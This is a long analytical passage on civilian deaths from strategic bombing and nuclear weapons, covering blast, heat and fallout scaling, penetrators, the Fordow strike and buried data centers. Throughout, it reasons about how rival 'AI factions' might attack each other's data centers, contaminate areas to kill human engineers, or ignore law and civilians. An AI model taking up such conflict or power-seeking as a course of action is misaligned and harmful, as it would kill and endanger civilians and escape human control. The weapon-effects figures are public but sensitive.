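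The Survey estimated that bombing killed about 300,000 German civilians and made 7.5 million homeless. Most later estimates of the dead are higher. The Survey also found that production in ten German cities attacked by British bombers before the autumn of 1944 usually recovered within a few weeks, partly because the factories were on the outskirts. Morale fell, but most people kept going to work. Heavier bombing from late 1944 hurt German industry much more, but so much else was failing by then that the Survey could not separate the effect of the city raids.

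### Tokyo

On the night of March 9, 1945, American bombers dropped 1,667 tons of bombs, mostly incendiaries, on the most crowded part of Tokyo and burned 15 square miles. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey counted about 185,000 people killed or injured. Estimates of the dead usually run from about 80,000 to more than 100,000, or around 50 for every ton of bombs.

The Americans had a military reason for burning neighborhoods. Factories with fewer than 250 workers produced half of Tokyo's industrial output, and many stood among the houses. A bomber at 30,000 feet could not pick them out, but fire destroyed them along with the houses, so planners could treat the whole district as one target.

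Warning and escape routes greatly reduced deaths. A later raid destroyed 47% of Yokohama, a city of 900,000, in under an hour but killed fewer than 5,000 people. By then many Japanese had left the cities. The authorities had also torn down houses to make firebreaks, which gave people a way out even though they did not stop the fires.

### Precision weapons

Attackers had much better weapons by the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Human Rights Watch estimated soon afterwards that bombs and missiles had killed at most about 2,500 to 3,000 Iraqi civilians. The table divides the number of civilians killed directly by the weight of the bombs. The figure for Japan leaves out the atomic bombs.

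| Campaign | Civilians killed directly | Tons of bombs | Deaths per 100 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1940–45 | 300,000 | 1,360,000 | 22 |
| Japan, 1944–45 | 230,000 | 160,800 | 143 |
| Iraq, 1991 | 2,500–3,000 | About 88,500 | 3 |

Precision explains only part of this fall. Fewer than one in ten of the bombs dropped in 1991 were guided, and many of the unguided ones fell on soldiers in the desert. The coalition also did not try to burn cities. Its worst single attack on civilians came in February 1991, when two laser-guided bombs killed more than 400 people in a Baghdad shelter that American planners had believed was a military command post.

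In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its army out of Kosovo. Human Rights Watch (2000) counted about 500 civilian deaths in 90 incidents. Its researchers visited 91 towns and villages over three weeks and inspected 42 places where civilians had died, according to The Irish Times' *500 civilians killed in bombing of Yugoslavia, report says*. The Pentagon had suggested that only 20 to 30 incidents killed civilians, while Yugoslavia had claimed as many as 5,000 deaths. Both governments had a motive to skew their numbers, so Human Rights Watch's count, which was made on the ground, is the best of the three.

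NATO released about 23,600 bombs and missiles, so roughly one civilian died for every 47 released. Human Rights Watch could identify the intended target in only 62 of the 90 incidents, so it is hard to say how many deaths came from misses.

In April 1999 NATO deliberately bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade, killing 16 staff. NATO called the station part of the government's propaganda machine and said its equipment also served military communications. A data center that runs a faction's models and stores a bank's records would be a similar dual-use target, serving both military and civilian purposes.

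### Deaths from lost water, heat and power

An attack can cripple an economy and kill few people directly, yet still endanger a whole population. The Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that about 650 bomber flights carrying 5,200 tons of bombs could have cut Japan's railways into five isolated zones. American bombers dropped twenty times that weight on Japanese cities. Cutting the railways would have killed far fewer people directly than bombing the cities did, but it would have stopped food from reaching them. By the summer of 1945, the average Japanese person was already living on about 1,680 calories a day.

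In 1991, bombing cut off most of Iraq's electricity and badly damaged its water and sewage systems. United Nations sanctions, imposed in 1990, made it hard to import food, medicine and spare parts. Iraqis suffered, but researchers disagree about how many children died.

Several surveys suggested that the toll was enormous:

- A survey in late 1991 found that deaths before the age of five rose from 43 per thousand births to 128 in the first eight months of that year. This implied 46,900 extra deaths.
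- A small survey in Baghdad in 1995 led two researchers to suggest that sanctions had killed 567,000 children.
- A much larger survey by UNICEF and the Iraqi government in 1999 put the rate at 131 per thousand for 1994–99. UNICEF's director said that half a million fewer children would have died if the progress of the 1980s had continued.

Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) argue in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the 1999 survey to get the sanctions lifted. The government supplied the field staff in the areas it controlled. When interviewers went back to the Baghdad families from the 1995 survey, they could not confirm many of the reported deaths, and some turned out to be miscarriages or stillbirths. Three large surveys after the 2003 invasion found no huge rise in child mortality, and all put the rate in the late 1990s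 at around 40 per thousand.

The Geneva International Centre for Justice, an advocacy group, rejects this conclusion in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, saying that Iraqis held funerals for their children almost every day under the sanctions. This is evidence of suffering, but it cannot establish a national death rate. The later surveys also have a weakness, because older women tend to leave out children who died long ago. The organizers of the 2004 survey suspected that families had underreported deaths and interviewed every household again, but the rate was still low.

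The claim of half a million deaths is therefore probably false. A smaller rise is quite possible, and all three later surveys show a slight one between 1990 and 1991. Iraq had roughly 600,000 births a year, so 5 extra deaths per thousand births would mean about 3,000 more dead children annually. That is about as many people as Human Rights Watch thought the bombs had killed, and surveys could easily miss a rise of that size. None of these figures separates the effects of the bombing from those of the sanctions, the uprisings that followed the war, or the flight of refugees. The 1991 survey found its largest increase in the Kurdish north, where Iraqi troops had fought a rebellion.

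Russia began striking Ukraine's power system on a large scale in October 2022. The UN's human rights monitors attributed somewhat more than 100 civilian deaths to that winter's attacks. By the end of 2025 they had verified about 15,000 civilian deaths in the whole war, most of them near the front, and they think the true number is higher. Attacks on power stations and substations have thus caused a small share of direct civilian deaths.

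The indirect toll is much less certain. In January 2026, a Russian attack left about 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv without heat in freezing weather, and the mayor urged residents to leave if they could. No reliable national count of deaths from cold or interrupted medical care seems to exist. Ukraine has limited the harm with repairs, generators, heated public shelters and electricity from its neighbors. Repairs are dangerous, and Russian strikes have killed well over 100 Ukrainian energy workers since the invasion. Puerto Rico's long blackout shows that many people can die when repairs take months, even when no one attacks the repair crews.

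### How far the comparison with AI factions goes

AI factions would face some of the same choices, since the power stations that run data centers are dual-use targets too. If a rival still depended on human workers, a faction might also reason as Cherwell did and attack the homes of chip engineers when their factories were too well defended.

The German evidence suggests that destroying workers' housing is a poor way to stop factory production. The Japanese evidence is more mixed. The share of working hours lost to absence, sickness and air-raid alerts rose from 20% in 1944 to over 40% in July 1945, and output in plants that no bomb had hit fell to 54% of its peak. Shortages of food and materials account for some of this. Chip factories might be more vulnerable to losing staff than 1940s plants were, because their engineers' know-how is hard to replace.

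Terror bombing would make less sense against a rival AI, because frightened civilians would have no say in whether it surrenders. But a faction could still frighten people into refusing to work for its rival, or press a government to cut off the rival's electricity.

The comparison is weakest on restraint, because human attackers have had to think about law, public opinion and reprisal. Britain at first limited its bombers to clearly military targets, partly to keep the sympathy of neutral countries and partly to avoid giving Germany an excuse to retaliate. For a long time its War Cabinet also refused to allow night raids on factories in occupied countries, to avoid killing friendly civilians. In 1999, after daylight strikes on bridges killed civilians, American commanders restricted such attacks to the evening and night, and in May they stopped the US Air Force from using cluster bombs,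 The Irish Times reported. British forces kept using them.

Restraints on attacks against war industry often fail. Britain was bombing whole cities within sixteen months of entering the Second World War. The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian figures over the strikes on Ukraine's grid, but the strikes have continued.

These weak restraints might have even less effect on an AI faction. It could ignore a court that couldn't punish it, and it would need public goodwill only while it needed people's help. Reprisals against civilians would not deter a faction that didn't care about any civilians. A faction with many human supporters would have more to lose, and might spare the other side's people as long as its rival did the same.

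## Nuclear blast, heat and fallout

A nuclear weapon that explodes near the ground harms people far more directly than one that explodes above the atmosphere. Roughly half the energy of a near-ground explosion goes into blast and about 35% into heat. The rest is nuclear radiation, released partly within the first minute (prompt radiation) and partly later by radioactive dust (fallout). The explosion's electromagnetic pulse damages electronics only within a few miles, according to FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* (2022).

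The standard reference on these effects is *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, which Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan compiled for the US government in 1977. It draws on the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and on later tests in Nevada and the Pacific, in which engineers exposed houses, trucks, radios and power lines to measured blasts.

### Blast

The blast is a wave of compressed air with a violent wind behind it. It is usually measured by its overpressure, the air pressure above normal, in pounds per square inch (psi). At 5 psi the wind reaches 163 miles per hour, according to Glasstone and Dolan's chapter *Air Blast Phenomena in Air and Surface Bursts*. That wind can kill people by throwing them against objects, though the pressure itself does not crush them.

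In the Nevada tests, a 5 psi blast damaged ordinary wooden and brick houses beyond repair, but radio and television sets still worked, even some that had fallen several feet or lay under debris. A 3 psi blast badly damaged two light industrial buildings but barely affected the machines inside, according to the chapter *Structural Damage from Air Blast*. Many data centers are also large, lightly framed sheds, so an attacker might destroy the building and leave a good share of the servers usable.

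The tests probably understate the danger to equipment, because no fires followed them and no rain fell on the exposed machines. In Japan, fire and falling roofs damaged many machine tools.

The tests also covered a small power system. At 5 psi the transformers survived, but the blast broke the substation's batteries and blew down four of the 15 wooden poles that carried the local lines. Glasstone and Dolan thought a utility could repair such a line within a day or so with parts it normally keeps in stock. But after a real explosion, every line in the district would need the same crews at once, and some of the crews would be dead or injured.

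### Heat

The heat from the fireball travels in straight lines, so any opaque wall stops it. A windowless server hall would shield both the machines and the staff inside, but people outdoors would be burned. Ordinary window glass lets about 80% of the heat through, according to *Thermal Radiation and Its Effects*. The blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines and shorting electrical wiring, and it bursts the water pipes that firefighters depend on. A data center's diesel tanks and batteries could feed a fire.

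Burns caused very roughly half of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study for the US Congress reproduced by Atomic Archive, reports that one weapon could cause more than 10,000 severe burn cases, while the whole United States could treat 1,000 or 2,000 at the time.

In Hiroshima, the average distance from the point beneath the explosion at which half of the people survived was 0.12 miles (about 200 meters) for those in concrete buildings. For school staff and pupils outdoors, it was 1.3 miles, according to *Biological Effects*. Technicians inside a solidly built data center could therefore have better odds of survival than a pedestrian several times farther away.

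### The cube-root law

The distance at which a blast reaches a given overpressure grows with the cube root of the yield. If d₁ is that distance for yield W₁, the distance for yield W₂ is

d₂ = d₁ × (W₂ / W₁)^(1/3).

The distance at which a nuclear blast wrecks buildings grows with the cube root of the yield, because the energy spreads through a volume of air, and volume grows with the cube of distance. The damaged area grows with the square of that distance, and so with the yield to the power two thirds. A thousand times the yield wrecks buildings ten times as far away, over a hundred times the area. Full-scale tests confirmed this law for yields into the megaton range.

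As weapons get bigger, the distance at which heat causes serious burns grows faster than the distance at which blast causes damage, because heat spreads over the surface of a sphere while blast energy fills its volume. The distance at which prompt radiation kills grows much more slowly, because air absorbs the radiation strongly. Prompt radiation therefore causes a smaller share of the deaths from bigger weapons.

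### A 100-kiloton burst

The Nagasaki bomb, at about 22 kilotons, severely damaged light steel factory buildings out to 1.8 kilometers and collapsed houses out to 2.3 kilometers. Blast distances increase with the cube root of yield, so a 100-kiloton explosion at the equivalent height would do the same damage about 1.66 times as far away, out to about 3.0 and 3.8 kilometers.

Other estimates are similar. According to Atomic Archive, the overpressure from a one-megaton air burst exceeds 5 psi at 4 miles, which scales to 3.0 kilometers for 100 kilotons. A rule of thumb from Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Effects of Nuclear Explosions* gives 4.6 psi at 3.4 kilometers.

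If 35% of a 100-kiloton explosion's energy is released as heat, that is about 3.5 × 10¹³ calories. Spread over a sphere with a radius of 4.5 kilometers, it comes to about 14 calories per square centimeter, some of which the air would absorb or scatter. About 8 calories per square centimeter are enough to cause third-degree burns, which destroy the full thickness of the skin, so 4.5 kilometers is a reasonable burn radius on a clear day. The congressional study's burn distance for one megaton implies a radius closer to 3 kilometers for 100 kilotons. Haze, clouds and clothing all affect the distance at which people would be burned.

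| Effect of a 100-kiloton air burst | Distance | Area within that distance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt radiation dose of about 5 gray outdoors | 2.0 km | 13 km² |
| Light steel factory buildings wrecked | 3.0 km | 28 km² |
| Houses collapse | 3.8 km | 45 km² |
| Third-degree burns on bare skin | 3–4.5 km | 28–64 km² |

The circle for lethal radiation lies inside the other three. In Hiroshima and Nagasaki, people close enough to receive a lethal dose were more likely to die outright from blast or heat, according to *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*.

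The Nagasaki figures also allow a rough estimate of deaths. The bomb killed 88% of the civilians within 0.6 miles, 34% of those between 0.6 and 1.6 miles, and 1% of those between 1.6 and 3.1 miles. If those distances also grow by a factor of 1.66, a 100-kiloton air burst over a district with 1,000 residents per square kilometer would kill about 26,000 people. This estimate could be too low because later counts of the dead at Nagasaki are higher than the ones used here, or too high because the victims had no warning and many lived in wooden houses and wore light summer clothes. Either way, the toll would be far above that of the 2026 drone strikes on data centers.

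### Radiation doses for people and chips

The gray is a unit of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of a body or a chip. Without intensive medical care, a dose of about 4 gray to the whole body over a short time kills roughly half of the people who receive it, usually within two months, because their bone marrow stops making blood cells. Chips fail when radiation causes enough electric charge to build up inside their insulating layers.

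| Dose | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 4 gray | Half of exposed people die |
| About 20 gray | Memory errors began in an AI chip that Google tested |
| Tens to hundreds of gray | Ordinary commercial chips fail |
| 1,000–10,000 gray | Limit for many radiation-hardened chips |

In 2025, Google reported a radiation test of an AI chip, done as part of a plan to put such chips in orbit. The chip's memory was the part most vulnerable to radiation, and the accumulated dose caused no permanent failure at 150 gray, the highest dose tested. Ordinary AI hardware may therefore start making errors at about five times the dose that kills half of the people exposed to it, though destroying the hardware takes a much higher dose. Radiation-hardened chips can withstand far more, but they are usually much slower.

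These figures apply to radiation that arrives over minutes or days. Prompt radiation from the explosion could crash or destroy a chip that would easily survive the same dose from fallout. Part of it reaches the chip within about a millionth of a second and frees charge throughout the silicon at once. The sudden currents can scramble memory or start an internal short circuit that burns the chip out unless something cuts the power quickly. Neutrons also knock silicon atoms out of place.

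At 100 kilotons this makes little difference to an ordinary data center, because the blast wrecks the building at those distances. It could matter for vehicles and robots strong enough to survive the blast. Some military electronics guard against it by shutting off briefly when they detect the flash.

### Fallout

If the fireball touches the ground, it vaporizes soil and debris, and the rising cloud can draw up thousands of tons of dirt, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Nuclear Detonation Effects*. Radioactive material from the weapon sticks to the particles. The heaviest fall nearby within minutes, and wind carries others tens or hundreds of kilometers.

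Fallout is the most unequal of the four effects, because it breaks nothing and its radiation kills people at doses that chips survive. Its radiation fades quickly. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate drops to a tenth each time the hours since the explosion multiply by seven. If R is the rate one hour after the explosion, a person who stays outdoors from then until hour t receives a total dose of about

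D = 5R × (1 − t^(−0.2)).

Suppose the radiation dose rate one hour after the blast is 3 gray per hour, which a 100-kiloton ground burst could cause tens of kilometers downwind. Someone outdoors would receive 4.8 gray by hour seven and about 8 gray, usually a fatal dose, by the end of the second day. Someone in a basement that cuts the dose by 90% would receive 0.8 gray over those two days and would very probably survive. An unprotected server outdoors would receive about 13 gray in a year, less than the dose at which Google's chip began to make errors, and one inside a concrete building would receive far less.

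Many American homes lack adequate protection against fallout, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Response Guidance*. It advises people in poor shelter to go to a better building if they can reach one within 15 minutes. They can follow this advice only if they know fallout is coming, and a war between AI factions might already have cut off their phones and broadcasts.

Fallout can sicken people without disabling machines. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, more than 100 kilometers away. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. The boat sailed back to Japan under its own power and later served for years as a training ship.

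Very strong radiation can still stop machines. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, remote-controlled machines sent to clear debris from the roof soon broke down. Radiation on parts of the roof was dozens of times stronger than in the example above, and the debris also jammed the machines. Soldiers did much of the work, in shifts of a few minutes or less.

A data center in the fallout area would lose its workers first. Staff and repair crews would have to flee or shelter for days, and few drivers would deliver diesel. The servers could run until the power or cooling failed, and would then stop, mostly undamaged. A site maintained by robots could keep working much longer.

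Fallout would favor a faction that no longer needed human workers. Such a faction could contaminate the area around a rival's plants, wait for the rival's engineers to die or leave, and send in robots. Human armies couldn't easily stop this, because their soldiers would face the same doses.

The advantage would shrink with time. In the example, the dose rate after two weeks is about a thousandth of its initial value. A worker could then do short jobs outdoors, though two or three full shifts would reach the US annual dose limit for radiation workers. The wind might also shift and carry the dust over the attacker's own human allies.

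### Air bursts and ground bursts

An explosion high enough to keep its fireball off the ground causes little local fallout, as at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It also damages buildings over a wider area, because the part of the blast wave that bounces off the ground merges with the part still spreading outward.

| | Air burst | Ground burst |
|---|---|---|
| Distance for building damage | Up to 3.0 km for light steel buildings in the example | About three-quarters as far |
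| Heat reaching a given distance | Most | Half to three-quarters as much |
| Local fallout | Little | Heavy, over a long area downwind |
| Where most victims are | Around the site | Around the site and downwind |

A ground burst whose blast reaches three-quarters as far as an air burst's covers only 56% of the area. An attacker that wanted to wreck a spread-out chip plant or a city's power lines would do more damage with an air burst, which would also kill more people nearby. A ground burst would kill fewer of them, but its fallout would endanger people far away who have no connection to the target. An attacker has more reason to choose a ground burst against a target strong enough to survive an air burst, such as a bunker. A faction that buried its computers for protection could therefore expose the public to more fallout.

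Cities burn after either kind of burst, and the soot from many such fires could cut harvests around the world.

### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb was nearly the opposite of a weapon that harms machines more than people. It was a small hydrogen bomb that released more of its energy as neutrons and less as blast and heat. Samuel Cohen, a consultant to the Livermore weapons laboratory, generally gets credit for inventing it in 1958. He claimed to have worked it out with a slide rule in 15 or 20 minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb*.

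The neutron bomb was intended for use against Soviet tank crews in Europe. Armor protects a crew well against blast and heat but less well against neutrons, and an ordinary nuclear weapon strong enough to stop the tanks would also have flattened nearby German towns. Cohen wanted a relatively "clean weapon" with as little fallout, blast and heat as possible, according to Time's *How the Neut Came to Be*. An editor's note in Cohen's *Confessions of the Father of the Neutron Bomb* (2006) calls it the most moral weapon ever invented because it was meant to reduce the killing of civilians.

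According to a common comparison, a one-kiloton neutron weapon matched the radiation of an ordinary 10-kiloton weapon. By the rules of thumb used above, it would wreck houses out to about 0.7 kilometers and give people in the open a lethal dose out to about 1.3 kilometers. The popular description of a bomb that kills people and leaves buildings standing would fit only the area between those distances, where most buildings would stand, though thick walls would save some of the people inside.

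The description still did great political damage. In June 1977 the Washington Post called the weapon a "killer warhead" in a headline, according to *The Neutron Warhead*, and Congress split over the weapon. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had earlier compared its supporters to robbers who try to kill a man without staining his suit. Cohen's defenders thought it perverse to demand that a bomb destroy more buildings, but many people felt that building the weapon meant valuing property above life.

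A more practical worry was that a less destructive nuclear weapon would be more likely to be used. Kaplan (1978), in *Enhanced-Radiation Weapons*, doubted that such weapons were useful and warned that they could lead to an all-out nuclear exchange. Their effect on soldiers was also less certain than their name suggested. Stopping a tank crew at once takes around 80 gray, and a soldier who received 5 or 10 gray might fight on for days before dying.

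President Jimmy Carter deferred production of the neutron bomb in 1978 because he thought its political disadvantages outweighed its military advantages, according to Viola's *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* (2015). Sixty-two members of Congress had signed a letter urging him to stand firm, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*. Ronald Reagan's administration went ahead with production in 1981. His defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said infantry could fight closely behind the weapon, as they do behind ordinary artillery. According to *Neutron Bomb*, Army experts admitted this was an exaggeration but expected the weapon to harm civilians and towns less than standard warheads would. The United States kept its neutron warheads at home and had dismantled them all by 2003.

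Such a weapon was unpopular because it killed people while sparing property, and an AI faction might want it for the same reason. It could kill the people who ran a rival's data center and leave much of the hardware for the attacker. But the flash of radiation would probably crash the servers and might ruin some, and workers with slowly fatal doses would have days to wipe the machines or wreck the cooling. Against a site that robots maintained, the weapon would do little except kill bystanders.

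## Buried and hardened computing sites, and the weapons built to reach them

An owner who fears missiles or nuclear weapons can put a data center underground or inside a mountain. Rock stops drones and most missiles, weakens an electromagnetic pulse, and protects the technicians as well as the chips. But an attacker that wants to destroy the site then needs a more powerful weapon, and the rock doesn't protect people who live nearby from it.

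### How burial can raise the human toll

A long-range drone that can stop an ordinary data center carries about 50 kilograms of explosive, which would not damage a vault under 80 meters of rock. The attacker could instead use penetrators, heavy bombs that dig into the ground before they explode. If the vault is too deep for those, only a nuclear weapon can crush it, and a deeper vault takes a higher yield.

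Even a 10-kiloton weapon, small by nuclear standards, puts about 100,000 times as much energy into its blast as that drone does. By the cube-root law, its blast therefore covers about 2,000 times the area, and each further tenfold increase in yield multiplies the area by about 4.6. A bomb meant to crush a vault also has to explode at or near the surface, so its fallout reaches people downwind.

The attacker might decide that the vault isn't worth the effort of attacking, in which case burial makes people nearby safer too. It might also find a way to stop the computers without reaching them.

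### Missile silos

The United States and the Soviet Union escalated in a similar way during the Cold War. In the 1960s both began to keep long-range missiles in concrete silos that could survive a nuclear explosion fairly close by, and both built warheads to destroy the other's silos. Some Soviet missiles carried single warheads of well over 10 megatons.

Better accuracy later reduced the need for such yields. Under the cube-root law, halving a warhead's typical miss distance has the same effect as multiplying its yield by eight. The yield of American land-based warheads fell from more than a megaton in the 1960s to about 300 kilotons in the 1980s, yet the newer warheads were better at destroying silos.

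The smaller warheads would still have had to explode near the ground, where they cause heavy fallout. The United States put its silos in thinly populated country, mostly on the Great Plains. Even so, the 1979 congressional study estimated that an attack on the silos alone would kill 2 to 20 million Americans, most of them through fallout and many of them far from any silo.

### The 2005 study of nuclear penetrators

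In the early 2000s, while the US government was studying a new nuclear penetrator, Congress asked the National Academies what such a weapon would do to people. The resulting National Research Council report, *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), remains one of the most detailed public studies of the subject.

A bomb that explodes on the surface sends most of its energy into the air. If it explodes a few meters underground, much more of the energy goes into the ground as a shock wave, which can collapse tunnels. The committee calculated that detonating the bomb at that depth reduces the yield needed to destroy a buried target by a factor of 15 to 25.

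Earth-penetrating nuclear weapons don't go deep enough to contain their explosions. According to the National Research Council, a 300-kiloton explosion would have to occur at the bottom of a carefully sealed hole about 800 meters deep to keep its radioactive gases in. The council calculated that a penetrator would reach only about 12 meters in medium-strength rock, and it leaves an open hole behind it. Even a one-kiloton explosion needs about 60 meters of dry hard rock to contain it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Earth-Penetrating Weapons*. The explosion therefore throws radioactive soil and rock into the air. The council concluded that a penetrator causes practically as many casualties as a surface burst of the same yield, so it reduces casualties only by allowing a lower yield.

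The committee used Washington, D.C., as an example, assumed that everyone was outdoors, and counted deaths and serious injuries together. It estimated about 100,000 casualties from a 10-kiloton penetrator and about 800,000 from a 250-kiloton surface burst, which would do the same damage to a buried target. A blast with 25 times the yield covers about 8.5 times the area, close to the eightfold difference in casualties. The match is partly coincidental, because fallout caused most of the casualties in both cases.

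Blast area is a less reliable guide elsewhere, as the committee's hypothetical targets show. One was three kilometers from the center of a city of 3 million people, and two were in the countryside.

| | Target in or near a large city | Remote target |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties, from low to high yields | Thousands to more than a million | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands |
| Effect of ten times the yield | About twice the casualties | 6–10 times the casualties |
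| Effect of using a penetrator instead of a surface burst with 25 times the yield | 2–10 times fewer casualties | 10–100 times fewer casualties |
| Effect of wind on deaths from fallout | More than tenfold | More than a hundredfold |

A faction that put its vault in empty country would spare most people from the effects of a small bomb, but much of that protection would be lost against a large one, which can spread fallout over distant towns. In a city, a small bomb already hits the most crowded districts, so a larger one adds fewer casualties than its area suggests.

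The committee thought its casualty estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten. The United States had carried out only three nuclear tests at comparably shallow depths, and none was in rock. Staying indoors would cut casualties by a factor of up to four in the city and by a factor of two to eight at the remote sites. An attacker could also reduce casualties by warning people or waiting for a favorable wind. An AI faction would have little reason to do either unless it needed people's goodwill, and a warning would help its rival.

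These weapons also cannot destroy a site that is deep enough. Most of the underground command centers the committee described were less than 250 meters down, but a few were at 500 or 700 meters, too deep for a one-megaton penetrator to destroy by the committee's calculations. An attacker could still collapse the entrances.

### The strike on Fordow

The best recent test of conventional bombs against a buried site is the American attack on Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant under roughly 80 to 90 meters of mountain. On June 21, 2025, American bombers dropped 12 penetrators of 30,000 pounds (about 13.6 metric tons) each on the plant (American University, 2025). The Pentagon agency responsible for such weapons had been planning an attack on Fordow for about 15 years (Washington Examiner, *Intel community’s ‘final’ assessment on Iran strikes*). But in January 2025 it had reportedly told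 officials that these bombs would not go deep enough and that only a tactical nuclear weapon would destroy the plant (Reader Supported News, *US Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites Only Set Back Program by Months*).

President Donald Trump said the strike had "obliterated" the site. Fortune (2025) reported that an early American intelligence assessment found the entrance had collapsed but the underground structure had survived, and that the White House called this assessment flatly wrong. The early assessment estimated that the strikes had set Iran back a few months, while the Pentagon estimated one or two years and Israel's atomic energy commission "many years". The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* cites unnamed officials who said most of the centrifuges were intact.

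Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought it "extremely unlikely" that centrifuges had survived at the three sites the United States attacked, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*. He based this on the size of the bombs and the delicacy of the machines. A plant can therefore lose its equipment even if its tunnels hold. Chips have no fast-moving parts and would probably survive shaking better than centrifuges, although cooling pipes might not.

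In October 2026, Grossi told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the bombed facilities, NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* reports. This doesn't settle how badly the strike damaged Fordow, since inspectors still can't get in and Iran might have left the site alone because it expected another attack.

The strike seems to have done little harm to people outside the plant, and the IAEA reported no rise in radiation beyond the bombed sites. The United States could have used a nuclear weapon but accepted an uncertain result instead, probably largely because of fear of retaliation and the long-standing taboo on nuclear use. An AI faction might not be restrained by either. It would also face the same doubt about whether a buried target was still working, which could tempt it to strike again with a more powerful weapon.

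Hiding a site may work better than digging deeper. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, which Iran had declared at Isfahan the year before, according to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*. A large AI data center would be harder to hide because it needs big power lines and gives off a lot of heat.

### Newer bombs for buried targets

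The United States has one nuclear penetrator, the B61-11, which replaced the much larger B53 bomb in the 1990s. Independent analysts put its yield at about 400 kilotons, compared with about nine megatons for the B53, so its blast area is about an eighth as large. It would still be catastrophic near a city. The more powerful penetrator that prompted the 2005 study never went into production because Congress would not pay for it.

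In October 2023, the Defense Department announced another version of the B61 nuclear bomb, the B61-13, for use against harder targets and large military areas. The first one was ready in May 2025. Analysts estimate its maximum yield at about 360 kilotons, compared with 50 for the recent B61-12, which would give it about 3.7 times the blast area. Some saw it mainly as a political bargain to let the Pentagon retire the roughly 1.2-megaton B83, which would lower the highest yield in the American arsenal.

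The US Air Force is also working on a conventional successor to the bombs it dropped on Fordow. In 2025 it hired the engineering firm Applied Research Associates to develop prototypes of this Next Generation Penetrator. A better conventional bomb could spare people by making a nuclear bomb unnecessary, at least until owners bury their sites deeper.

### The Emirati plan and the price of a bunker

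After Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates revised its plan to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 26-square-kilometer site in Abu Dhabi. It now expects to spread the project across the country, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (September 2026). To protect the sites, officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling systems. They might also build some sites underground and put those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

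Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not learn how close the new plan was to being final. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. The 1-gigawatt first phase would stay at the original site, near an air base that hosts American troops. Iran had published a video in April naming it as a possible target. Warner (2026) reports in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that the new Dubai airport might also go partly underground.

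Data centers already operate in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers in several countries. Building a new bunker in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as a new building above ground, according to Larry Hall, who owns a bunker real estate firm in Kansas. He told Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, that an underground data center would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three for one above ground. Hall sells bunkers, so he knows the prices but also has a commercial interest in them.

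The extra cost of burial might not matter much to an owner of AI chips. Epoch AI projects that the first phase of the Emirati campus will cost $37.9 billion. If that phase needed four million square feet of floor space, which is a rough guess, burying it would add about $4 billion at Hall's prices, or around a tenth of the projected cost. The true cost would be higher, since his prices leave out power and cooling, which are harder to provide underground.

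Construction time could matter more than cost. A faction that expected war within months could not wait three years for a new vault, so it might take over an existing mine or bunker. Hall's firm priced one 54,000-square-foot bunker at $45 million, less per square foot than he quotes for a new building above ground. Few old bunkers are nearly as large as a large AI site, and fewer have enough power for one.

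### Does an attacker need to reach the vault?

The main objection to the escalation argument is that a vault full of working computers depends on fuel and cooling from outside. A one-gigawatt site running on diesel generators would burn about six million liters of fuel a day, or about 200 tanker loads. It would also give off enough heat to warm about 400 Olympic swimming pools by 10°C in under 12 hours. The owner has to get rid of that heat at the surface, through cooling towers or pipes to a river or the sea.

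An attacker could therefore shut down the vault with the same cheap drones that can shut down an ordinary data center, by hitting its substations, cooling towers or fiber links. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, who leads cybersecurity for the Emirati government, said in November 2026 that protection has to extend to "the substations, cable routes and subsea links" that keep a data center running, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach to power* (2026).

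Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment plant, offers some support. On June 13, 2025, more than a week before the American bombing, Israel destroyed the plant's electricity supply. The IAEA at first saw no sign that bombs had hit the underground hall, but Grossi thought the sudden loss of power had probably ruined many of the centrifuges inside. The agency later found evidence of direct hits, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage the power cut caused.

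A power cut would do less lasting harm to chips, so the attacker would have to strike again after each repair. This is affordable with drones, but it works badly for an attacker that is running out of them or cannot wait.

The owner could bury the power supply too. The Soviet Union built three reactors inside a mountain at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia to make plutonium, and one of them also supplied heat and electricity to the town. The reactors drew their cooling water from the Yenisei River, so the site was still vulnerable outside the mountain. A vault with its own reactor would be harder to cut off from power, but bombing it could release radioactive material from the reactor as well as from the weapon.

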